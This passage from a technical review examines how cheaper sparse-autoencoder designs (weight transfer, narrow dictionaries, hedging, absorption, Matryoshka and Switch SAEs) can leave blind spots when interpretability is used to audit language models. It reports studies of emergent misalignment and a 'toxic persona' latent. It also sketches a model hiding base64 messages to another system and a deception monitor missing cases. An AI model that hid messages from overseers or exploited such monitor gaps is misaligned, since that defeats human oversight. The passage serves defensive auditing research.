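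The usual scores for attribution graphs would not reveal skipped steps. The replacement score, for example, is the share of influence on the output that passes only through latents, not through any reconstruction error. Zhuo and colleagues raised it from 0.577 to 0.617 by letting the number of latents vary between layers. But the lookup table in the toy network would get a perfect score despite skipping a step, because it has no reconstruction error.

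Lange and colleagues propose penalizing the sum of the separate decoder norms, the same penalty that produced Delisle and Tan's layer-exclusive latents. One reader who tried this on Qwen3 models reported little change in how active latents were spread across the layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five layers, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoders instead of 3,240, and no latent could skip more than a few steps at a time.

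## What does an autoencoder inherit when it starts from another's weights?

Transferred initialization trains a separate SAE for each layer but shortens the training by starting from another SAE's weights, usually those of a neighboring layer. The new SAE may stay fitted to the old layer, so that a feature that exists only in the new layer never gets a latent.

### From one layer to the next

*Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this on a small model, Pythia-160M, by the group behind Group-SAE. The group first trained an ordinary SAE for each of the 12 layers on 1 billion tokens, with an expansion factor of 8 (6,144 latents).

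Reusing a layer's SAE unchanged on a neighboring layer worked only partly. The SAE reconstructed the preceding layer's activations better than the following layer's, probably because layers mostly add to the residual stream. Ghilardi and colleagues caution that such reuse may be unreliable in applications.

They then trained the borrowed SAEs further, on up to 500 million tokens and at a third of the original learning rate. Forward transfer starts a layer's SAE from the previous layer's weights, and backward transfer starts it from the next layer's. To compare the results, they took a score $C$ for how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction and rescaled it:

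$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{C_{\text{transferred}} - C_{\text{neighbor unchanged}}}{C_{\text{from scratch}} - C_{\text{neighbor unchanged}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the transferred SAE is as good as one trained from scratch. After 100 million tokens, transfer in either direction had closed at least 80% of the gap at ten of eleven layers. The one exception in each direction was the transfer between layers 5 and 6, where the neighboring layer's SAE, used unchanged, was already nearly as good as a new one, leaving almost no gap to close. After 500 million tokens, the value exceeded 1 at two layers in each direction, so "nearly matches, and sometimes beats" is a fair summary for cross-entropy. Backward transfer gave better reconstructions on average than forward transfer.

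Forward transfer reduced total training steps by 42%, and backward transfer by 46%. The saving cannot reach 50% under this scheme because every second layer still needs an SAE trained from scratch to supply the starting weights. The estimated saving in an appendix is 25% if the transferred SAEs train on 500 million tokens and 45% if they train on 100 million. Starting with a single SAE and passing weights from layer to layer through the whole network would save over 80% by the same arithmetic, but anything wrongly inherited could then accumulate over eleven steps.

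On three small language tasks, including subject-verb agreement, the most important transferred latents also accounted for the model's answers better than the most important latents from SAEs trained from scratch. Human annotators who read 32 latents per SAE found no clear difference in interpretability.

Many latents in the transferred SAEs kept the meaning they had in the source layer. Latent 949 of the layer-8 SAE, for example, responded to much the same text after transfer to layer 7 and to layer 9. Ghilardi and colleagues call this "feature transfer" and found it mainly among the most interpretable latents. They warn that it may stop a transferred SAE from finding new, layer-specific features.

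They also compared each transferred SAE with the from-scratch SAE for the same layer, using mean maximum cosine similarity. The similarity declined with depth and dropped sharply for the SAE that started from the last layer's weights. Yet that SAE closed 94% of the cross-entropy gap after 100 million tokens and 98% after 500 million. It supported the model's predictions almost as well as the from-scratch SAE did, so checking only cross-entropy would not have revealed that its dictionary was noticeably different.

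### Why a latent may stay where it starts

Training pushes a latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\big]$$

which is the remaining reconstruction error, averaged over tokens and weighted by the latent's activation. If the borrowed SAE already rebuilds most of the variance, the error is small. For a latent whose feature persists into the new layer, the error is also nearly unrelated to when the latent fires, so the latent barely moves. It has no reason to move, and this is where transfer saves compute.

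A latent can also get stuck on a feature that has become less useful. Suppose an old feature appears on a share $p$ of tokens, a new one appears on a larger share $q$, and the two never appear together. Both have strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and only one latent is available. The latent reads and writes the old direction, so the average squared error is $q$. Moving it to the new feature would reduce the error to $p$.

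Gradient descent has to make this move gradually, by turning the latent through an angle $\theta$. With no threshold, the error along the way is $p\sin^2\theta + q\cos^2\theta$, which falls throughout. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.3, the latent doesn't fire on the new feature until $\sin\theta$ exceeds 0.3, at about 17 degrees. Until then the error is $q + p\sin^2\theta$, which rises, so the latent never starts to turn, even though turning all the way would lower the error. A latent with random starting weights has no old feature to lose. A real dictionary has thousands of latents, and a little-used one might learn the new feature instead, so this example shows that latents can get stuck but not how often they do.

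Some experimental evidence suggests that short training doesn't repair poor starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs for GPT-2 and built new dictionaries from them. After brief tuning, dictionaries built from the latents most likely to reappear in a fresh training run did nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, while those built from the least likely latents remained much worse.

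Inherited latents can still change when the activations change enough. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained SAEs on successive checkpoints of a language model. Each SAE started from the previous one and needed less than a twentieth of the usual steps. Some latents kept responding to the same token throughout, while others took on a new meaning, and their directions kept drifting even after the meanings had settled. However, activations change much more as a random network becomes a trained one than they do across a single layer.

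### Persistence, inheritance or both?

A transferred SAE can resemble its source either because the features persist from one layer to the next or because training barely changed the latents. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how much SAEs of adjacent layers overlap when both are trained from scratch. Ghilardi and colleagues did not measure this because it would mean comparing every latent in one SAE with every latent in the other. With 6,144 latents per layer, that is about 38 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare in seconds.

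The overlap would also need to be compared with a baseline from two SAEs trained on the same layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two runs shared about 30% of their 131,000 latents on Llama-3-8B and 42% of their 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Even across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one.

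Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but not all. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it. An auditor with only the second SAE would have had no such latent, even though neither run used a shortcut.

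The 30% figure depends on the SAEs being compared and on how their latents are matched. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries and more active latents reduce the overlap, and that longer training increases it. SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which used a looser matching rule and 96 SAEs for GPT-2, reports that an average latent has a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports overlap near zero for TopK SAEs with $K = 256$, however many tokens they trained on. The Pythia SAEs in the layer-transfer study were narrow, so two from-scratch runs might well have shared more than 42%. Using 30% as the baseline would then exaggerate the role of inheritance.

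Shared starting weights can mislead researchers even when nobody intends a transfer. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used that suite to match latents between layers of Gemma-2-2B, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the common seed. That weakens the evidence that features keep their meaning for about five layers. The layer-skipping result is less open to this objection because it depends on whether later layers can still use the information.

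A proper control would compare the SAE for one layer, say layer 5, with three others.

| Compared with layer 5's SAE | What the overlap reflects |
|---|---|
| A second SAE for layer 5, with new random weights | How far two training runs agree about the same activations |
| An SAE for layer 6, with new random weights | That agreement, minus whatever changed between the layers |
| An SAE for layer 6, started from layer 5's SAE | The same, plus inheritance |

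Suppose the overlaps were 60%, 55% and 90%. A real change between the layers would then account for only 5 points, and inheritance for 35. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses part of this design to follow features through a model's training. It trains a separate SAE for each checkpoint and layer, matches their features afterwards, and repeats the whole analysis with independent starting weights.

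Inheritance isn't necessarily harmful. If a region of activation space can be divided up in several equally good ways, the inherited weights may only determine which one the new SAE uses, and that would make latents easier to follow from layer to layer. An auditor cares more about whether features are missing. To test for that, one could train several SAEs from scratch for each layer and list the latents that recur at layer 6 but match nothing at layer 5. These are the best candidates for features that layer 6 added. One would then count how many of them appear in the transferred SAE and how many appear in an additional SAE trained from scratch. If the transferred SAE has clearly fewer, the shortcut caused a blind spot.

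This takes many training runs, but only for one pair of layers. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* suggests a way to use fewer. Six statistics from a single run ranked a recurring latent above a non-recurring one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone.

### From a base model to its chat version

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by finetuning it. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether the base model's SAE still works on the chat model. At layer 16 of Mistral-7B, it very nearly did. Inserting the base SAE raised the chat model's cross-entropy on web text by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model. The gap in unexplained variance was larger, at 39% for the base SAE and 31% for the chat SAE, even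 though the base SAE used more latents per token (126 against 101). Those extra 8 percentage points could include a feature that matters in conversations but hardly affects predictions on web text.

The result also held for a small Qwen model but not for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during finetuning. In all these tests, Kissane and colleagues excluded tokens whose activations had extremely large norms, because the borrowed SAEs could not reconstruct them. These were fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly at the start of a text or at newlines.

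A little further training fixed this. After 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, the Mistral base SAE was about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 800 million, and it used fewer latents per token. This 160-fold reduction in data is far larger than the reduction between layers. But the activations still came from web text, and in a small check on about 50 instructions, both the base and the chat SAE rebuilt activations less well than on web text. Kissane and colleagues also did not compare individual latents or their interpretability, so the result doesn't show whether the tuned SAE gained latents for anything the chat model had newly learned.

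How well reuse works seems to depend on how much the model has changed and where in the network the SAE sits. For Gemma 2 2B, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. Transfer therefore added almost no error, although the SAE was already inaccurate on the base model. In *DLM-Scope*, base SAEs worked on the instruction-tuned version of a diffusion language model at five of the six layers tested, but did noticeably worse at the deepest. Similarity in Pythia-160M also collapsed at the deep end of the network.

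An SAE can also remain usable after its model is pruned, which means removing some of the model's weights to reduce the compute it needs. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), one method removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B and raised the FVU of Google's SAE only from 0.011 to 0.024. A cruder method raised it to 0.077 and reduced L0 from 11.4 to 4.5. A drop in L0 like that is an easily measured sign that a reused SAE no longer fits the model.

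In *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested what text an SAE for a chat model should train on. They trained every SAE on the chat model's own activations, without reusing any weights, and varied only the text: web text in fixed-length blocks, conversations joined into such blocks, or one whole conversation at a time. They call the last method FAST. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of the latents from FAST got a top rating for interpretability, compared with 10.2% for joined conversations and 7.0% for web text.

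The headline reconstruction errors for a Qwen model (0.65 for FAST and 5.20 for web text) are base-2 logarithms and cover only special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat. Converted back, the errors are about 1.6 and 37, so on those tokens the error of the SAE trained on web text was about 23 times as large. Over all tokens, the differences were much smaller. At one layer of the Llama model, FAST's error was about 17% lower than with web text and 2% lower than with joined conversations.

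These markers matter to an auditor because Li and colleagues also found that changing latents at special tokens altered the quality of the model's answers. A base SAE tuned only on web text has had almost no training on them. Starting from existing weights and then tuning on real conversations, as Google did for Gemma Scope 2, avoids at least this problem.

### From a small model to a large one

Two models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, so one cannot use the other's SAE directly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted two affine maps between a layer of a small model and a similar layer of a larger one from the same family. One matrix, $P_\downarrow$, takes the large model's activations down to the small model's space, and the other, $P_\uparrow$, takes them back up. Mapping down, applying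 the small model's SAE and mapping up again amounts to a new SAE for the large model, with weights

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}$$

and corresponding changes to the biases.

This new SAE has a blind spot by construction. Activations have 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M, so the transferred latents can read and write only within a 512-dimensional part of the larger space. They cannot detect anything the larger model represents only in the other 256 dimensions. Between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, such a transfer raised the FVU from 0.21 to 0.42.

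Further training lets the latents move into the missing dimensions. For Pythia-160M, starting from the transferred weights cut the compute needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30–50%. This figure includes the compute for fitting the maps but not for training the small model's SAE, so the method saves compute only if somebody already has or wants that SAE. For narrow dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more compute than it saves.

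Chen and colleagues also found that latents' directions changed less during training when they started from transferred weights than from random ones. They conclude that the transferred latents began closer to their final directions. This is plausible, but the directions would also change little if the latents were stuck on the small model's features.

Some kinds of features transfer worse than others. To sort them, Chen and colleagues had a language model change the content of sentences but keep their structure, so a sentence about buying fruit might become one about fostering pets. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version, like one for the last comma in a list, and semantic if it fired on only some. Before any further training, they compared each latent's estimated effect on the next token in the small model with its effect after transfer. Structural latents transferred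 fairly consistently, while semantic ones mostly transferred either well or badly.

Steering vectors that change the language of an answer similarly transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for the more common ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a borrowed SAE is weakest on the concepts that only the larger model represents, and these may include some that auditors most want to find.

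### OpenAI's persona latent

The strongest evidence for reuse in a safety audit comes from OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied why finetuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues found their main latent in finetuned versions of GPT-4o with an SAE trained on the base model. The SAE covered the middle layer, had 2.1 million latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They applied it unchanged to the chat model, before and after the harmful finetuning.

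They ran 44 test questions through both versions and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestrained character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the misaligned models. Its change in activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Its activation also rose in models finetuned on only 5% bad data, which still scored zero on the misalignment test.

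An SAE borrowed from another model can expose the cause of a dangerous behavior and even give early warning of it. One SAE also worked for many finetuned models, and training a new one for each would have been extremely expensive.

But this was a favorable case, because the feature apparently existed before the finetuning. Wang and colleagues chose pretraining text for the SAE because they hypothesized that the important representations form during pretraining. Later work supports this hypothesis. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found in four open models that harmful finetuning amplifies latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned version of the model exists. A base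 SAE can have a latent for a feature that already exists, but it is much less likely to have one for something that finetuning creates. Minder and colleagues point out that finetuning introduces many of the behaviors people want to study.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy because they already knew about the behavior, could provoke it readily and were comparing models before and after a brief, narrow finetuning. They suggest that longer finetuning may require other tools, such as crosscoders. As a partial check, they repeated the ranking without the test questions, using only the finetuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, high enough for an auditor working down the list to reach it. Two of the other nine latents fell outside the top 1,000.

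In another experiment, models finetuned on human-written data gave some answers that the grader counted as misaligned, but the toxic persona latent was not very active. Wang and colleagues think these models were mostly incoherent, though they could not rule out real misalignment. Ranking the base SAE's latents cannot rule it out either, because a cause that has no latent in that SAE would not appear in the ranking. To look for such a cause, they would have to train an SAE further on the finetuned models' activations and steer with any latents that the base SAE lacks.

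## What happens to features when the dictionary is too narrow?

The simplest way to save money on an SAE is to give it fewer latents, because this doesn't require choosing which layers to group or which weights to reuse. But the model still has the same number of features, so each latent has to cover more of them. Some latents become so broad that they hide distinctions an auditor needs, and others mix in parts of features that have no latent of their own. A wider dictionary reduces both problems, but it also makes general latents more likely to fail to activate on cases they should cover.

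### One latent for many cases

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the same one-layer transformer. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern they named feature splitting.

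Together, the three latents seemed to cover the same text as the original one. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, but the third was unclear at first. A token that strongly activated it decodes to six spaces in a row, which led the researchers to decode the top examples for all three latents. Only the third latent's examples contained readable text. So the model distinguishes base64 that encodes text from base64 that encodes other data, which nobody could have learned from the 512-latent dictionary.

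Suppose a model hides a message to another system in base64. An auditor with the narrow dictionary would see the base64 latent fire, just as it does for an embedded image, and the latent's label is unlikely to help distinguish the two. Paulo and colleagues wrote each label from 40 random passages on which the latent fired. If a dangerous special case makes up 0.5% of the text on which a broad latent fires, the chance that none of the 40 passages shows it is $0.995^{40} \approx 82\%$. One odd passage among 40 probably wouldn't change the label anyway.

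Bricken and colleagues were not very worried about narrow dictionaries. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of very specific features, grouped in tight clusters, and that a narrow dictionary summarizes it. Such a summary is useful for getting an overview of a large model, but the specific latents can differ in how they affect the model's output. The 512-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" more likely. In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a more specific version for machine learning text made "dataset" more likely instead. Latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so an auditor can't always find the special cases by looking for more specific versions of one broad latent.

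### Is there a width at which the dictionary is complete?

A narrow dictionary would still cover everything, though coarsely, if widening it only split existing latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by "stitching", or moving latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one for the same layer. A latent is novel if adding it improves the reconstruction, whereas adding information the narrow SAE already represents usually makes the reconstruction worse because that information is counted twice.

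In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in a wide SAE had no close match in a narrow SAE with 768 latents, and adding latents like these to the narrow SAE tended to improve it. One of the unmatched latents fires on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it fires, the narrow SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wide SAE's was 0.29 higher, so the narrow SAE misses something about the phrase that the wide one captures.

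Many of the other latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. With three colors and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. The sparsity rule therefore favors the combinations, even if the model represents color and shape separately. To find them, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. These parts explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

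Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete set of basic features, and that users should choose the width to suit the task. They studied only two small models and no very wide SAEs, but their result is evidence against Bricken and colleagues' hope that a large enough dictionary would converge on the "true features". An auditor therefore can't treat any one width as the reference for checking the others.

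### Feature hedging

When a feature has no latent of its own, part of it can end up in the latent for a related feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that training on squared error encourages this.

Take two perpendicular features of length 1, one for code that handles logins and one for a backdoor in such code. On 20% of tokens only the login feature is active, on 5% both are, and on the rest neither is. The dictionary has room for one latent. Let its direction lie at an angle $\theta$ from the login feature toward the backdoor feature, and let its activation be the projection onto that direction. The average squared error is then

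$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that represents only logins has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.050, all from the missing backdoor feature. But the error reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees, where $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$. Training therefore tilts the latent toward the backdoor feature, which it isn't supposed to represent.

The tilted latent activates at 0.97 on ordinary login code and 1.20 on login code with a backdoor. It would still get the label "login code", and an auditor would have little reason to care that it sometimes fires slightly more strongly. The reconstruction is no more help, because it contains the backdoor feature at a strength of 0.28 when there is a backdoor and 0.22 when there isn't.

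Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on synthetic data with these probabilities. The latent's cosine with the less common feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the main one, close to the 0.24 that the calculation predicts. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't reduce the tilt, because the tilt doesn't make the latent fire on more tokens.

They also varied how the features occurred together. When the less common feature appeared mostly without the main one, the latent picked up a negative amount of it. When the two features were independent, the latent picked up none of the less common feature, but the decoder's constant bias term added a little of it to every reconstruction. When the features were positively correlated but each could appear alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty did prevent the mixing.

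The size of the tilt depends only on how often the features appear together compared with how often the main one appears alone. If backdoors were a hundredth as common as ordinary login code, the best latent would tilt by 0.6 degrees and remove about 1% of the error that the missing feature causes. So the rarer a feature without its own latent is, the less it tilts the latents of related features, and a very rare one hardly tilts them at all.

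Hedging is harder to measure in a language model, where nobody knows the true features. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the expanded SAE and an unmodified copy. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. The "hedging degree" is how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement along random directions. It was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tested.

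Some of that decline may come from the measure itself, which averages over all the old latents. If 64 new latents disturb a fixed number of old ones, the average falls as the dictionary grows. A case study gives more direct evidence. A latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on web-page code that loads CSS files, which control a page's appearance. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use when linking such files.

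An auditor can't detect hedging just by comparing a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, hedging tilted both by about the same amount, which would leave the cosine between them high. *HiPACE* (2026), a paper on absorption, however, describes hedging as a mismatch between the two directions and argues that a median cosine of 0.94 rules it out as an explanation for its results.

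### Feature absorption

If the SAE in the example gets a second latent, it can then represent both features exactly, in either of two ways. Each feature can have its own latent, or one latent can represent "login code with a backdoor" while the login latent stays off whenever that one fires.

| Dictionary | Squared error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, logins only | 0.050 | 0.25 |
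| One latent, tilted (hedging) | 0.038 | 0.25 |
| Two latents, one per feature | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two latents, login latent silent on backdoors (absorption) | 0 | 0.25 |

Both two-latent dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the one with the silent login latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *A is for Absorption* and named it feature absorption. They proved that it lowers the loss in a simple case like this one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the proof doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features.

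To find absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter. They trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B's activations and looked for matching latents in Google's SAEs. At layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a good detector for words starting with S. But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead.

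Latent 1085 is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" probe. Its cosine is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing latent 1085 made the model much worse at naming the first letter. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the latent had little effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the part of the latent that its label doesn't cover.

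Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, with average rates of up to about 0.35 according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure counts a case only if the general latents are all inactive and a single other latent dominates. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token.

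Widening the dictionary reduces hedging because more features get their own latents, but those extra latents can then absorb the general ones, which limits how much an auditor gains. Absorption is probably the lesser problem for someone exploring a transcript, since some latent still fires on "login code with a backdoor". It is more serious for a monitor that relies on one general latent. Chanin and colleagues warn against assuming that a latent tracks every case of something like deception. A monitor with a "deception" latent could miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own latents.

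### Too few active latents

Like a narrow dictionary, a wrong L0 can force latents to mix features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on synthetic data built from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

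At an L0 of 5, the SAE with the mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so here they would have rejected the correct dictionary. Better training can't fix the problem either, because the mixed latents have the lower error. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from the correct dictionary in a smaller example and set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2, training moved it away from the correct dictionary.

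An SAE that started with too low an L0 didn't fully recover when its L0 was raised to 11 later in training, while one that started with too high an L0 did. With transferred initialization, an SAE that starts from the weights of a very sparse one might therefore keep the sparse SAE's mixed latents, even with a better L0. However, the experiment changed L0 within a single training run and didn't move weights between layers.

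The true L0 is unknown for real models, so one test is to measure the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix in the same features should point in more similar directions, which would raise this average. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also classified text best at an L0 of roughly 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the recommended range for Gemma Scope 2 is 30 to 60.

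That doesn't make 200 the right setting for every SAE. In some tests, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so this measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. *A is for Absorption* found that the latents for first letters were cleanest at much lower values, around 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Perhaps no single L0 suits every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. With a higher L0, the auditor also has proportionally more latent activations to sort through.

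### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known response to absorption is to train a narrow dictionary inside a wide one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named the design after Russian nesting dolls. With $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ for the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2$$

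In the main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, so they tend to represent general features, while later latents can add detail.

In the login example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the login latent. If that latent doesn't activate on a login with a backdoor, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error on that token is 2 instead of 1, so the loss now penalizes absorption.

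At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE with the BatchTopK rule. It needed one latent per first letter on average, instead of three. It had modest drawbacks, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72% and taking about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, it affected the model's next-token predictions about as much as ordinary SAEs did. It also did better on tests of whether latents isolate a single concept, and most of its scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

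But the small inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. In the example, the inner login latent still reduces its error by mixing in some of the backdoor feature, as it did when it was alone. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds some, so with the right weight they roughly cancel. On synthetic data with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents.

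For Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on several tests. Heavier weights on the inner dictionaries worked better for spurious correlation removal, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed that one weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

Google has already used a version of the Matryoshka loss to train the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that different training runs or sparsity levels may still give different features. An auditor can expect fewer holes in the general latents, but has no guarantee that a particular dangerous feature will get a latent.

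### Keeping the width and cutting the computation

Other designs try to avoid narrowing the dictionary by reducing the compute each latent needs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides the dictionary among several smaller SAEs, called experts. A small router sends each activation to only one expert, so with 16 experts, an activation passes through a sixteenth of the latents.

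On GPT-2, these Switch SAEs often reached the same squared error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute, but they needed more latents to do so. At equal width they were somewhat worse, partly because several experts learned copies of the same feature. Near-identical copies took up 5–10% of the latents. The gap at equal width was small for the residual stream but larger elsewhere. For the attention output at layer 8, explained variance fell from 0.846 with TopK to 0.803 with Switch.

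Duplicate latents make auditing harder because a feature may have a different latent in each expert, and a monitor that covers only one of them will miss the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. The result looks much like absorption but has a different cause. With 24,576 latents split among 128 experts, only 192 are available to describe each activation. Whether that brings back hedging is an open question, since Mudide and colleagues measured reconstruction, interpretability and duplicates but didn't test steering or circuit discovery. Splitting the dictionary saves only compute, because someone still has to store and label every latent.

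*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reduces the size of the encoder instead. Its KronSAE computes two short lists of scores, $u$ and $v$, and makes a latent for every pair:

$$f_{ij} = \sqrt{\text{ReLU}(u_i)\,\text{ReLU}(v_j)}$$

For example, lists of 4 and 8 scores give 32 latents but need only 12 encoder rows. The decoder still has a separate direction for each latent, so the total number of parameters falls by about 31%. The paper reports only small changes in explained variance, and the gap to an ordinary SAE narrows as the dictionary grows.

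A KronSAE latent fires only if both of its scores are positive, like a logical AND. This may suit features that combine two conditions, such as "a backdoor in login code". But many latents share each score, so a feature that doesn't share a condition with others may be hard to represent, and missing it would barely lower the explained variance.

### Which width should an auditor use?

The Gemma Scope 2 team recommends wide dictionaries for finding latents related to a behavior, but suggests that 16,384 latents may be preferable to 262,144 for tracing circuits. They say wider dictionaries make the analysis richer, but the resources needed to trace circuits can grow very large, especially for the bigger models.

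This advice is sensible for keeping costs down, but it causes a problem when an audit involves both tasks. An auditor might find a suspicious latent in the wide dictionary, then try to trace its causes in a dictionary one-sixteenth as wide, which may have no matching latent. In that case, the circuit would show a broader latent, such as "login code", or the feature would be left in the reconstruction error.

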